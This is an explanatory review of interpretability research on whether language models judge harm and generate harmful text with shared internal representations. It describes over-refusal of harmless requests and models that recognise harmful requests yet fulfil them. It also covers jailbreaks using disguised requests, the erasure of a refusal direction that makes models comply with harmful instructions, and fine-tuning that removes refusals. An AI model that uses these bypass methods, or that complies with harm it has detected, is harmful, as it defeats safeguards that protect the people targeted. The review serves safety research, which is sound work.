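# Do language models judge harm and generate text with the same internal representations?

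## The question and the tools for studying it

A large language model is a program that continues text. It can write an essay on request, and it can answer questions about an existing essay, including whether the essay could do harm. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how such models work inside, want to know whether a model uses the same mechanisms to write harmful text as it does to judge whether text is harmful.

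A language model asked to "write an email that tricks a pensioner into giving up her bank password" may comply or refuse. Researchers can also put a question before the same request, asking the model whether the request is harmful, yes or no, or why it is harmful. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) treat these as four abilities (generation, refusal, detection and explanation) and measure each separately. An automatic classifier scores generation from 0 to 1, with low scores for answers too vague to be useful. They measure refusal by counting stock phrases such as "I cannot", and use a second language model to score explanations from 1 to 5. The detection score is the average of how often the model answers "yes" to harmful requests and how often it answers "no" to harmless counterparts, so a model that always answers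 "yes" scores 0.5.

Refusing a request and detecting that it is harmful are separate behaviors that are easy to confuse. A model might refuse to explain how to kill the lights in a bedroom, because of the word "kill", and still answer correctly that the question is harmless. It might also write the email to the pensioner and then, when asked, call the request harmful.

The four answers may all depend on a single internal representation of the request as harmful. Or the model may have learned four separate skills from different parts of its training data, and these usually happen to agree. As long as they agree, it is hard to tell the two possibilities apart from the answers alone.

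### What happens inside a model

A model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Each layer adds to every token's vector, partly by bringing in information from earlier tokens and partly by processing each token alone. The vector at any layer is therefore the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). The model uses the last token's final vector to compute a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, appends it to the text and runs again.

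An activation is the vector that a model holds at one token and one layer. The weights are the numbers that determine what each layer adds. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the models that Orgad and colleagues study, has about 8 billion of them. Activations change with every new text, while weights change only when somebody trains the model further.

*Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content? (2026)* traces how a model processes harmful requests. It reports that early layers detect that the prompt is harmful, late layers produce both a response and a signal of harm, and a small set of neurons (single units of the network) near the end uses that signal to let the response through or turn it into a refusal. If that account is right, whether judgment and generation share representations depends on which layers are examined, because generation and refusal start from the same early layers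 and separate later.

Training sets the weights. Developers start with random numbers and adjust them in many small steps until the model predicts the next token well across a huge body of text. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Safety training is fine-tuning meant to make the model refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones, for instance by rewarding the better of two answers. Developers choose the examples and the training procedure, but not which weights produce the new behaviour or whether the model's existing ability to write harmful text changes at all.

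Safety training can also be bypassed by certain prompts, known as jailbreaks, that lead a model to fulfil requests it would normally refuse. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes developers combining several safeguards to limit the damage when one fails. A successful jailbreak shows that the model can still write the harmful text after safety training, but not whether it failed to detect the harm or detected it and answered anyway. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found cases of the second kind in Llama2-Chat-7B, Llama3-Instruct-8B and Qwen2-Instruct-7B, where the models accepted some harmful requests whose activations still resembled those of harmful requests they refused.

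### Three meanings of "shared"

When researchers report that two abilities share a representation, they can mean different things. The weakest claim is *shared information*, which means that researchers can read the same property, such as the harmfulness of the request, from the activations in both tasks. *Shared control* is a stronger claim and means that changing the activations along one direction alters both behaviours. *Shared weights*, the strongest claim about mechanism, means that both behaviours need the same weights and fail together without them.

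Two tasks can share information without sharing control, as the example of the pensioner's email shows. Suppose a model marks the request as harmful in its activations while reading it. The request appears both in the prompt that asks for the email and in the prompt that asks for a verdict, so a researcher will almost certainly find the mark in both, which is why shared information is a weak claim. Now suppose the verdict depends on the mark but the writing does not. If the researcher erases the mark, the verdict flips to "no", while the email stays the same word for word.

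In a slightly different case, the mark controls both the verdict and the writing, but one group of weights turns the mark into a "yes" and another turns it into an email. Changing the mark then affects both behaviours, but removing the second group of weights stops the email without changing the verdict.

Judging harm and generating harmful text can also share weights simply because both require the model to read English. Removing those weights would make both tasks fail without showing anything about harm. Orgad and colleagues ran a control experiment of this kind, in which they removed the weights most responsible for answering trivia questions. Harmful generation declined roughly in step with factual recall. Shared weights are therefore evidence about harm only if researchers have first excluded the weights that nearly every task uses.

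### Reading activations with probes

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property of a text from a model's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method, which researchers first used largely to study linguistic properties. To build a probe for harm, a researcher runs harmful and harmless requests through the model, saves the activations at one layer, and trains the probe to separate the two groups. If the probe also works on new requests, the activations at that layer contain information that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

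The simplest such rule needs only two averages. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but imagine a model with two. Over many harmful requests the average activation is (3, 1), and over many harmless ones it is (1, 1). Subtract the second from the first:

(3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0)

The result is a direction, here one that runs along the first number and ignores the second. To classify a new activation, say (2.6, 1.4), multiply it with the direction number by number and add up:

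2.6 × 2 + 1.4 × 0 = 5.2

The same sum gives 6 for the harmful average and 2 for the harmless one. The halfway mark is 4, so the new request counts as harmful. Zhao and colleagues compute their harmfulness direction with this same subtraction. Their classifier also labels a new activation by which average it is closer to, but it compares angles instead of distances and pools the result over all layers.

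A successful probe shows that information is present, but Barez and colleagues list several reasons not to conclude more than that. Later layers may never use the information, which can be left over from earlier processing. The probe may also have detected something that is only correlated with harm. If the harmful requests in the training set contain more alarming words than the harmless ones, the direction found by the subtraction above will partly reflect those words, which is one reason to test on requests like the one about the bedroom lights. A complicated enough probe can also fit noise. A common check is to train the same probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its accuracy comes from its own flexibility. A failed probe doesn't show that the information is absent, because the model may hold it in a form that the probe is too simple to find.

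### Changing activations by steering

Steering puts a direction back into the model. While the model processes a text, the researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activations and watches what the model then writes:

new activation = old activation + α × direction

The number α sets how much of the direction is added. A harmless request with activation (1.2, 0.5) scores 2.4 on the rule above. Adding the full direction (2, 0) moves it to (3.2, 0.5), which scores 6.4, well above the threshold for harmful. With α = 0.5 it moves to (2.2, 0.5) and scores 4.4, just above the threshold. The reverse operation removes the direction entirely, so (2.6, 1.4) becomes (0, 1.4), which scores 0.

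The evidence about the model comes from its behaviour after the push. The change in score is not evidence, because the researcher directly changed the number that the score measures. If the model now answers "yes" when asked whether a harmless request is harmful, the direction influences detection. If the same push also changes whether or how the model fulfils requests, that supports the view that the direction helps control both detection and generation. If generation in this toy model depended only on the second number, pushing along (2, 0) would not change it, no matter how well the probe worked.

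*When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) reports a similar gap between reading a property and changing it. Probes on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct ranked a harmful response above a safe one about 97 to 98 percent of the time. But across Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two simple forms of steering barely affected how often one jailbreak succeeded. The rate was 41.1 percent without steering, 40.7 percent with a difference of averages added, and 40.9 percent with a direction taken from a probe. A more elaborate steering method lowered it to 30.8 percent. The comparison is loose because the probing and the steering used different models, but the results are a reason not to assume that a property that is easy to read will be easy to control.

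Successful steering shows that a direction has a causal influence on behaviour, but it does not reveal the mechanism. Barez and colleagues point out that steering can disturb several features at once or work through a route the model does not normally use, and that a direction found on one set of data may fail on another. The model may also represent the same concept in other places, so an effective direction may not be the only one, and the model may have used a direction even if deleting it has no effect.

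### Removing weights by pruning

In pruning, researchers permanently set chosen weights to zero and test which abilities the model has lost. To choose the weights, Orgad and colleagues take a collection of harmful responses and estimate how much removing each weight would lower the probability of those responses. They then select the highest-ranking weights, leaving out any that also matter for ordinary tasks. This removes about 0.0005 to 0.001 percent of the model's weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

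The reasoning comes from neurology, where doctors have long studied which abilities patients lose after damage to one part of the brain. If damage removes one ability and leaves another intact, the two dissociate. A dissociation in one direction may only mean that one ability is harder than the other. Writing a usable harmful text takes hundreds of well-chosen tokens, while a yes-or-no verdict takes one, so almost any damage might spoil the writing first. In a double dissociation, one kind of damage removes the first ability and spares the second, and another kind does the opposite. A difference in difficulty alone cannot explain both results. Orgad and colleagues report a double dissociation between generation and refusal.

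Pruning can show that a behaviour needs certain weights, but not that those weights are enough to produce it. They are not enough, because a model left with only those weights stops working. Pruning also removes behaviour more reliably than knowledge. The pruned models largely recovered their ability to write harmful text after fine-tuning on a few harmful examples.

Probing, steering and pruning all require access to a model's internals, so most of this research uses models with published weights. These models typically have 7 to 32 billion parameters and were released between 2023 and 2025. Researchers don't yet know whether the findings hold for the much larger commercial models.

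### Emergent misalignment and models that check themselves

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse in unintended ways. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on harmful data from one narrow subject, such as bad medical advice, starts to misbehave on unrelated questions. Orgad and colleagues count a response as emergent misalignment only if it is misaligned, coherent and outside the subject of the fine-tuning data.

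Such a model complicates the use of models to judge their own work. If writing and judging depend on the same representations, whatever corrupts the writing may also corrupt the judging, and the check will then pass outputs it should catch. If they depend on separate representations, the model may still judge harm accurately while producing harmful text, so accurate judgement does not guarantee safe behaviour. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona (2026)* gives some early evidence for separation. In the activations of emergently misaligned models, a direction for harmful behaviour and a direction for self-assessment were nearly at right angles, like (2, 0) and (0, 1) in the toy model. The analysis is preliminary, and two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles, so the angle alone cannot show that the two work independently;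 testing that requires steering or pruning.

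## Comparing a model's verdicts with its own outputs

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, but "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15 was true or false. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava et al., 2023) opens with this example and proposes a way to measure how often a model's answers and verdicts disagree like this. The method needs only the model's answers, so it also works on commercial models.

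### Asking a model to check its own answer

Generator-validator consistency, in its simplest version, is the share of cases in which a model's verdict on its own response is "yes". A template turns an input, such as a sum, into a *generator query*, and the model's reply is the *generator response*. A second template puts that response into a *validator query*, such as "Is this answer correct?", and the same model's yes or no is the *verdict*.

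A validator that says "yes" to everything would score 100 percent on this measure without reading a single answer. Li and colleagues prevent this with the equivalent of a coin toss. The coin decides whether the generator query asks for a correct answer or a deliberately incorrect one:

r = 1 if the query asks for a correct answer, −1 if it asks for an incorrect one

v = 1 if the verdict is "true", −1 if it is "false"

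A case is consistent only if r = v. The validator that always answers "yes" now agrees with the coin half the time, so it scores 50 percent. For tasks where the model picks the better of two texts, the coin flip determines their order instead, which detects a model that always picks the first.

Li and colleagues found that, by this measure, GPT-3.5 was consistent 79.1 percent of the time and GPT-4 75.8 percent, averaged over five tasks. Alpaca-30B, an open model, averaged 59.9 percent over six. These models are now old, but the differences between tasks are still informative. GPT-4 scored 95.3 percent on trivia and 52.0 percent on a task where it had to stay in character despite a conflicting instruction.

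The sixth task asked the model to write either a harmless or a harmful reply to a harmful question, then judge whether its reply was harmful. Alpaca-30B scored 51.6 percent, close to chance, although its verdicts on this task were 85.7 percent accurate. A model can score near chance even when its verdicts are accurate. If it always writes a harmless reply, even when asked for a harmful one, and correctly judges every reply harmless, it scores 50 percent. Li and colleagues left the GPT models out of this task because those models gave the same stock reply to every query.

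A model can score high on consistency even when its answers and verdicts are both wrong. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca-30B only on pairs where the answer and verdict agreed. After three rounds, consistency on the harm task rose to 82.8 percent and verdict accuracy to 96.7 percent. The same method raised the smaller Alpaca-7B's consistency from 58.1 to 71.2 percent, but its verdicts were less accurate than those of a copy trained on all of the model's own answers, consistent or not.

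### Scoring every candidate answer

A consistency test covers only the answer the model gives. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model's verdicts on other possible answers also match how likely it is to generate them. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, they often didn't. The model readily agreed that poodles are mammals, although "mammal" was a relatively unlikely continuation of "A poodle is a kind of". Conversely, it answered "no" when asked whether olives are fruit, although "fruit" was the most likely continuation for olives.

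Each candidate answer gets two scores, both expressed as log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 when p is one half and negative below that. The generator score uses the probability that the model writes the candidate, estimated from the candidate's first token. The validator score compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" when the model checks the candidate. The measure of agreement is the correlation between the two scores, which ranges from −1 to 1.

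Here is an invented model completing the sentence about the poodle:

| Candidate | Generator score | Validator score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0 | 1 | yes |
| pet | −2 | −3 | no |
| mammal | −4 | 3 | yes |
| cat | −6 | −1 | no |

The likeliest answer is "dog" and the model endorses it, so the simple measure counts this as consistent. For the correlation, subtract each column's average (−3 and 0), multiply the results row by row and add up:

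(3 × 1) + (1 × −3) + (−1 × 3) + (−3 × −1) = 0

The last step divides this sum by a number that keeps the result between −1 and 1, so the correlation is also 0. The model gets a perfect score on the first test but does no better than chance on the second.

Something similar happened when Rodriguez and colleagues applied Li and colleagues' fine-tuning method to a real model, Gemma-2-2B, on a task about synonyms. Consistency rose from 41.5 to 93.4 percent, while the correlation fell slightly, from 0.58 to 0.55. They computed consistency here without the coin toss, so part of the rise may only mean that the model had learned to say "yes" more often.

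Their own method trains the validator to rank candidates in the same order as the generator. It raised the correlation on synonyms to 0.77, but the generator's accuracy dropped from 77.7 to 51.1 percent. It's also not clear that a high correlation is desirable, since a person can answer "dog" when asked what a poodle is and agree that it is also a mammal without being confused.

### Recognising a harmful request and fulfilling it anyway

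A model contradicts itself if it writes "15" and then denies that answer, but not if it writes the email to the pensioner and then calls the request harmful, because the request is harmful. The failure in the second case is that the model recognises the harm and writes the email anyway. The detection-generation gap measures this failure as the difference between how often a model recognises harmful requests and how often it refuses them.

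In *Why Not Act on What You Know?*, Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025) measured the gap between models' verdicts and their outputs on harmful requests disguised, for example, as fiction. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct identified 100 percent of one such set as harmful but declined only 34 percent. The researchers then gave five open models 500 requests disguised by another method, once asking whether the request was harmful and once without that question. A GPT model judged whether the answers were harmful.

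| Model | Detected harm | Answered safely | Detected harm, answered harmfully | Missed harm, answered safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 53% | 26.4% | 12.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 92% | 35% | 57.2% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 8% | 78.6% | 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 21% | 79.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99% | 37% | 62.6% | 1.0% |

Increasing model size improved detection much more than behaviour. The 70-billion-parameter Llama detected more of the harmful requests than the 8-billion-parameter one but answered fewer of them safely.

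Llama-3.1-8B answered safely on about 60 percent of the requests it had recognised as harmful and 38 percent of those it had missed. It may have answered safely more often on the recognised requests only because blatant requests are easier both to recognise and to refuse. Qwen2.5-7B did not show this pattern. It answered safely on 6 percent of the requests it had recognised and 14 percent of those it had missed, though the second figure rests on just 11 requests.

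All 500 requests were harmful, so a model that called everything harmful would get a perfect detection score. Qwen2.5-72B scored 100 percent, which could correspond to anything between 0.5 and 1 on the score that Orgad and colleagues use, because theirs also counts harmless requests. A proper control would disguise harmless requests in the same way. If the models called those harmful too, the gap between their verdicts and their outputs would be partly an artefact.

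The second problem is that a safe answer isn't always a refusal. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) includes an audit of 200 non-harmful answers in Chinese and Hindi from four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Of these answers, 40.0 percent were genuine refusals, and 51.5 percent either objected to the language or failed to produce anything usable. Among larger and commercial models, refusals were the largest group. If some of the small models' safe answers to disguised requests also came from failing to understand the request, those models refused less often than the table suggests.

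### Making the model judge first

Ding and colleagues used the gap to build a defence called SAGE, a prompt placed before every request. The first half instructs the model to look for harmful content, including harm hidden inside an innocent-looking task, and the second half instructs it to refuse if it finds any and to help otherwise. Across six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, SAGE stopped an average of 99 percent of the attacks.

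They also removed each half in turn and tested three open models on two kinds of disguised request. The percentages are the share of answers that contained no stock refusal phrase:

| Prompt | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 100% | 95% |
| Without the instruction to analyse | 84% | 28% | 35% |
| Without the instruction to refuse | 87% | 58% | 15% |
| Both halves | 0% | 0% | 2% |

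Ding and colleagues conclude that models that recognise a request as harmful don't refuse it unless they are told to. For Gemma, the evidence is weaker than the 87 percent suggests. GPT-4o also rated the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5, and the average was only 2.05 with the instruction to refuse removed, against 4.45 with no defence. On one kind of request the rating was 1.16, although 86 percent of the answers lacked a refusal phrase. Gemma had apparently stopped helping without using the expected words. By the harm rating, the instruction to analyse mattered more for this model than the instruction to refuse.

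DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in early 2025, writes out intermediate steps before it answers. When it had no defence, it still answered 84 percent of the disguised requests without a refusal phrase. With the SAGE prompt, which told it what to reason about, the figure was 0 percent, and the model consistently identified the harm in its written reasoning before it refused.

To find out why the gap exists, Ding and colleagues looked at how the same three open models processed 100 harmless, 100 plainly harmful and 100 disguised requests. They recorded the final layer's activation at the last token of each request and reduced it to two numbers to plot it. A straight line separated the harmless requests from the plainly harmful ones. Disguising a request moved its activation towards the harmless side, and adding the safety instruction moved it back.

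The movement in the plot could mean that the models stop representing the harm when they generate text and represent it again when they judge, but it may instead reflect the coming refusal, which Zhao and colleagues showed to be separable from harmfulness. The model's next word is computed from the same activation, so that activation will differ between a model about to write "I cannot" and one about to write "Sure", regardless of how each represents the harm.

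In a second analysis, Ding and colleagues measured which words of the prompt influence the output. They deleted each token in turn, noted how much the output changed, and listed the 15 most influential tokens. They call this attention, although it measures the effect of deletions and not the model's attention weights. Their overlap score is the share of the words in the original harmful request that appear on the list. For both Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the score was 0.33 when the models were judging and 0.16 when they were generating. The difference was smaller for Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 0.30 when judging and 0.21 when generating.

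The lists of words from when the models judged harm included words such as "stealing", which were replaced by words such as "create" and "summarize" when the models generated text. The lists for judging also contain "cannot" and "assist", which come from the refusal wording in the safety prompt. Because the models were instructed to refuse only when judging, some of the difference between the lists must come from those instructions.

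### Using the verdicts as a reward

If a model can recognise harm that it nevertheless produces, its verdicts could be used to train it. An overlapping team tried this in a second paper, *SDGO* (Ding, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They first measured the gap between detecting harmful requests and declining them in seven models, including the commercial GPT-4.1, and found it in nearly all. Qwen2.5-72B again detected 100 percent of the requests and declined 21 percent. The design and figures match those of the earlier paper, so the two results are better treated as one finding than as independent confirmation.

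During training, the model answers a request and then judges both the request and its own answer. The two verdicts set the reward:

| | Answer judged safe | Answer judged harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Request judged harmful | +1 | −1 |
| Request judged safe | +0.5 | −0.5 |

The model also judges whether a safe answer is appropriate. If the answer is off topic or refuses a reasonable request, the reward changes sign, which is meant to stop the model from refusing everything.

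The model writes eight answers to each request, and training compares each answer's reward with the average of the eight. If the model judges a request harmful, each refusal gets a reward of 1 and each compliant answer gets −1. With two refusals and six compliant answers, the average reward is (2 × 1 + 6 × −1) / 8 = −0.5, and the standard deviation is about 0.87. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives each refusal a score of (1 + 0.5) / 0.87, or about 1.7, and each compliant answer about −0.6. The update therefore makes refusals more likely, although no person labelled the request.

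The *safety gap* in this paper includes both requests that the model recognised as harmful but fulfilled and harmful requests that it failed to recognise but answered safely. After three rounds of training, the gap fell from 68 to 1 percent in Qwen2.5-7B and from 36 to 0 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. As judged by GPT-4o, Qwen gave harmful answers to 81 percent of the disguised requests before training and to none afterwards. On new requests, some with disguises not used in training, the rate fell from 51 to 3 percent. Refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous rose by four points in both models, to 6 percent in Qwen and 10 percent in Llama.

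This method worked well for making models safer, at least on two small models. What it reveals about representations is less clear, because other methods also reduced the gap. Fine-tuning Qwen on answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet brought the gap down to 6 percent without using Qwen's own verdicts, though it made the model refuse more harmless questions. For Llama, putting examples of refusals in the prompt was enough to bring the gap down to 0 percent, but it also cut the model's score on school mathematics from 88 to 33 percent.

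A follow-up experiment tests more directly whether the two abilities are connected. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 2,520 examples of detecting harm and checked whether it also declined more harmful requests. In the original model, harmful answers fell only from 51 to 46 percent, and for one type of disguised request they rose from 72 to 80 percent. In the version already trained on its own verdicts, they fell from 3 percent to 0. Ding and colleagues take this second result as a sign that their training had coupled the two abilities, but a starting rate of 3 percent leaves little room to see an effect. The first result is more informative because it suggests that training the ordinary model to detect harm does little to reduce its harmful answers.

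### Models that write better than they judge

In all these harm studies judging is the stronger ability, but other research has found the opposite. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) hypothesizes that models, unlike people, can learn to produce expert-looking work without a matching ability to understand it. The experiments tested understanding by having a model pick the right answer from several options and by questioning it about text it had written. GPT-4, for example, wrote a story in which friends spend years sketching designs for a house, then answered that the story mentions only one design.

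On 10 of 13 language datasets, at least one of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched or beat people at writing answers but did worse than people at choosing them. Accuracy at choosing depended heavily on the wrong options. When GPT-4 picked the right summary of a news article, it scored 100 percent if the wrong summaries were about something else and 19 percent if they were subtly wrong.

A more recent experiment points the other way again. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters invented facts, such as that "Hoibalbali" cures a made-up disease. After each pass through the training data, they tested whether the models could state each fact and whether they could verify it. They scored verification so that always saying "yes" earned no more than chance. The models learned to verify the facts before they could state them. When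 training moved on to unrelated material, the models lost the ability to state the facts sooner than the ability to verify them.

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 showed the same order on real data. They could neither verify nor generate facts that sources seldom mention, could only verify facts with somewhat more coverage, and could do both for well-covered facts.

The two results are compatible because the studies used different tasks. Confirming a short, familiar fact is easy, while telling a good summary from a subtly wrong one takes close reading. Most requests in the harm studies are easy to judge, because an aim such as shoplifting or breaking into a database is obvious when the request is stated plainly. A medical text with one dangerous dose in it might be harder to judge, and a model could well write the harmful sentence and fail to spot it.

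Davidson and colleagues also trained models to replace some facts with new ones. The models then gave the new answer instead of the old one, but when asked to verify the answers, they accepted both. The facts were harmless, but the result suggests that safety training may also improve a model's outputs without improving its verdicts.

Models also do not always favour their own work when they judge it. *RefusalBench* (2025) had models write and check test questions that a careful system should decline to answer. Most models were more lenient towards their own questions, by up to 25.8 percentage points. Claude 4 Sonnet was much harsher on its own. On one dataset, its pass rate was 75.7 percent in self-checks, compared with 97.3 percent in checks across models.

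### Why a gap does not prove separate representations

One shared representation could produce both 100 percent detection and 21 percent refusal, so these rates don't prove that a model judges harm and generates text with different representations. Suppose a model computes a single harm score for every request, answers "yes, harmful" when the score is above 4, and refuses only when it is above 6. A plain request for a bomb recipe scores 7, so the model recognises it as harmful and refuses. The same request in disguise scores 5, so the model still calls it harmful but fulfils it.

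If a model used one score with these two thresholds, it would never refuse a request that it failed to recognise as harmful, so the last column of the table of five models should be zero throughout. The figure for Qwen2.5-72B is zero, but only because that model recognised every harmful request. The figure for Llama-3.1-70B is close, at 0.6 percent. But Llama-3.1-8B gave safe answers to 12.6 percent of the requests despite failing to recognise them as harmful. Either this account is wrong for Llama-3.1-8B, or many of its safe answers were muddled rather than refusals, or the score changes from one prompt to the other.

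The score very likely does change, because the question "Is the following request harmful?" brings up harm before the model reads the request. Without the question, the prompt contains only the disguise, which is an instruction to finish a story or fill in a table. The models may hold one representation of harm that the question strengthens and the disguise weakens. One would expect to see Ding and colleagues' plot and word lists either in that case or if judging and generating used separate machinery.

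One way to separate these possibilities is to put the question after the request. Activations depend only on the text read so far, so the question can't change the activations over the request. Any difference between judging and generating must then arise later, in how the model uses those activations. In the experiments on the gap, the question came before the request.

Agreement between a model's verdicts and its outputs would not prove that they share representations either, since training such as SDGO can make two separate skills agree. The behavioural evidence does establish that these models often fulfil requests they can recognise as harmful, but finding out whether they register the harm while complying requires examining their activations.

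## Separate directions for harmfulness and refusal

Research on how chat models represent harmful requests mostly builds on a finding about refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the activations over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. They did this at every layer for each token between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply, and each difference gave one candidate direction. They kept the candidate that best switched refusal on and off while changing little else.

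Erasing this direction from every activation largely stopped the models from refusing. When the researchers built the erasure into the weights of Qwen-7B, the share of harmful requests it fulfilled in a standard test rose from 7.0 to 79.2 percent. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. When asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma-7B refused and wrote that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

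The push may have made Gemma classify yoga as harmful, or it may only have made Gemma refuse and then give the kind of reason that usually follows a refusal. The method for finding the direction can't show which happened, because these models refuse nearly all plainly harmful instructions and fulfil nearly all harmless ones, so subtracting the two averages mixes harmfulness with refusal. According to Zhao and colleagues, later papers often assumed that the refusal direction also represents harmfulness, and that erasing it makes a model mistake a harmful request for a harmless one.

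The claim that a single direction controls refusal also needs some qualification. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) repeated the erasure, which reduced refusals of harmful requests from 68 to 20 percent but did not eliminate them. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety and refusals because the model lacks an ability. The directions differed, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, so many directions can apparently control the same mechanism.

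### Two places to read the activations

Zhao and colleagues separated harmfulness from refusal by looking at two tokens, the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the chat template, just before the reply. A chat program wraps each request in this template, which adds a few tokens after the request to mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. The model has processed the whole request by the time it reaches either of the two tokens.

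Without the marker tokens, the share of harmful requests refused fell from 100 to 85.3 percent in Llama2-Chat-7B, from 96.0 to 58.9 percent in Llama3-Instruct-8B and from 98.0 to 81.3 percent in Qwen2-Instruct-7B. Part of the refusal seems to form only while the model processes the template.

To find out what each position encodes, Zhao and colleagues used a score built from two cosine similarities. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For an activation h, the score is

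s = cos(h, average of refused harmful requests) − cos(h, average of accepted harmless requests)

A positive score places the activation with the refused harmful requests. In the toy model, where the two averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), the activation (2.6, 1.4) scores about 0.985 − 0.958 = 0.027, so it falls on the harmful side. Doubling both numbers to (5.2, 2.8) leaves the score unchanged, because the score depends only on the activation's angle.

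Harm and refusal go together in the requests that define the two averages. The informative requests are those where they come apart, and their average scores place them as follows:

| Request | End of the instruction | End of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | with refused harmful requests | with accepted harmless requests |
| Harmless but refused | with accepted harmless requests | with refused harmful requests |

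At the end of the instruction, activations group by whether the instruction is harmful, regardless of whether the model then refuses. At the end of the template, they group by whether the model is about to refuse, though in Llama2 this appears only in the later layers. The grouping at the end of the template is consistent with the suspicion that Ding and colleagues' plot of disguised requests showed how the models were about to reply, not how they represented harm.

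The harmless-but-refused requests contain alarming words, as in questions about how to "strangle options" to make money. Their activations still fall on the harmless side at the end of the instruction, so the signal there reflects more than the number of alarming words. The evidence from the harmful requests is a little weaker. The models refused almost everything in the two benchmarks that supplied the refused harmful requests, so most of the accepted ones came from a third benchmark. Some of the distance between the refused and accepted harmful requests at the end of the template could therefore come from different subject matter.

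### When "no" means harmless

Zhao and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction at the end of the template. In Llama2, the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1. Adding either direction to the model's hidden states on harmless requests produced refusals. In Llama3, at the best layer for each, the harmfulness direction produced refusals 94 percent of the time and the refusal direction 100 percent. The harmfulness direction worked less well in Llama2 and Qwen2. Because both directions cause refusals, measuring refusals alone can't show whether they do different things.

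The reply inversion test makes them predict different words. The prompt states a request, such as killing the lights in a room, and then adds "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model has to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. "No", which in an ordinary chat would go with a refusal, now means that the request is harmless. A direction that represents harm should push the answer towards "Certainly", and a direction that only makes the model decline should push it towards "No". The usual results in Qwen2 were:

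| Request | Answer without steering | Steering | Answer with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | towards harmfulness | Certainly |
| Harmless | No | towards refusal | No |
| Harmless | No | away from refusal | Certainly |
| Harmful | Certainly | away from harmfulness | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | away from refusal | Certainly |

The third row gives the strongest evidence about the refusal direction. Moving away from that direction on a harmless request tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", as one would expect if the direction affected the model's tendency to answer no. If the direction represented harm, the same steering should make the request look even more harmless, and the answer should stay "No". The second and fifth rows are weaker evidence, since steering that did nothing would give the same answers. Zhao and colleagues found the same overall pattern in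 Llama3 and with differently worded questions.

In this test, unlike in the behavioural comparisons, the question comes after the request. The harmfulness direction is also computed from ordinary requests with no question attached, so the question cannot have created it. Whatever the direction represents is already present when the model reads a request it has only been asked to fulfil.

Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but they added the refusal direction to the whole prompt, including the template, because it had almost no effect when added to the request alone. This complicates the comparison, because the two kinds of steering differ in both the direction and where it was added. Still, the refusal direction's weak effect on the request supports their conclusion, since a direction that represented harm should have changed the model's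 verdict when added there.

The harmfulness direction is also an average over quite different harms. When Zhao and colleagues computed one direction per category of harm in Qwen2, the one for hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of 0.6 to the others. For the corresponding refusal direction, it was 0.89. They then steered harmful requests from this category away from harmfulness. Using the category's own direction changed every verdict to "No", while the direction for political campaigning changed 32 percent and the average over all categories changed 52 percent. The representation of harm thus depends more on the kind of harm than the refusal direction does.

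### Fine-tuning and the Latent Guard

If a model represents harmfulness and refusal separately, it should be possible to train away its refusals without changing how it represents harmfulness. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but the harmfulness score of those requests, measured at the end of the instruction, hardly changed.

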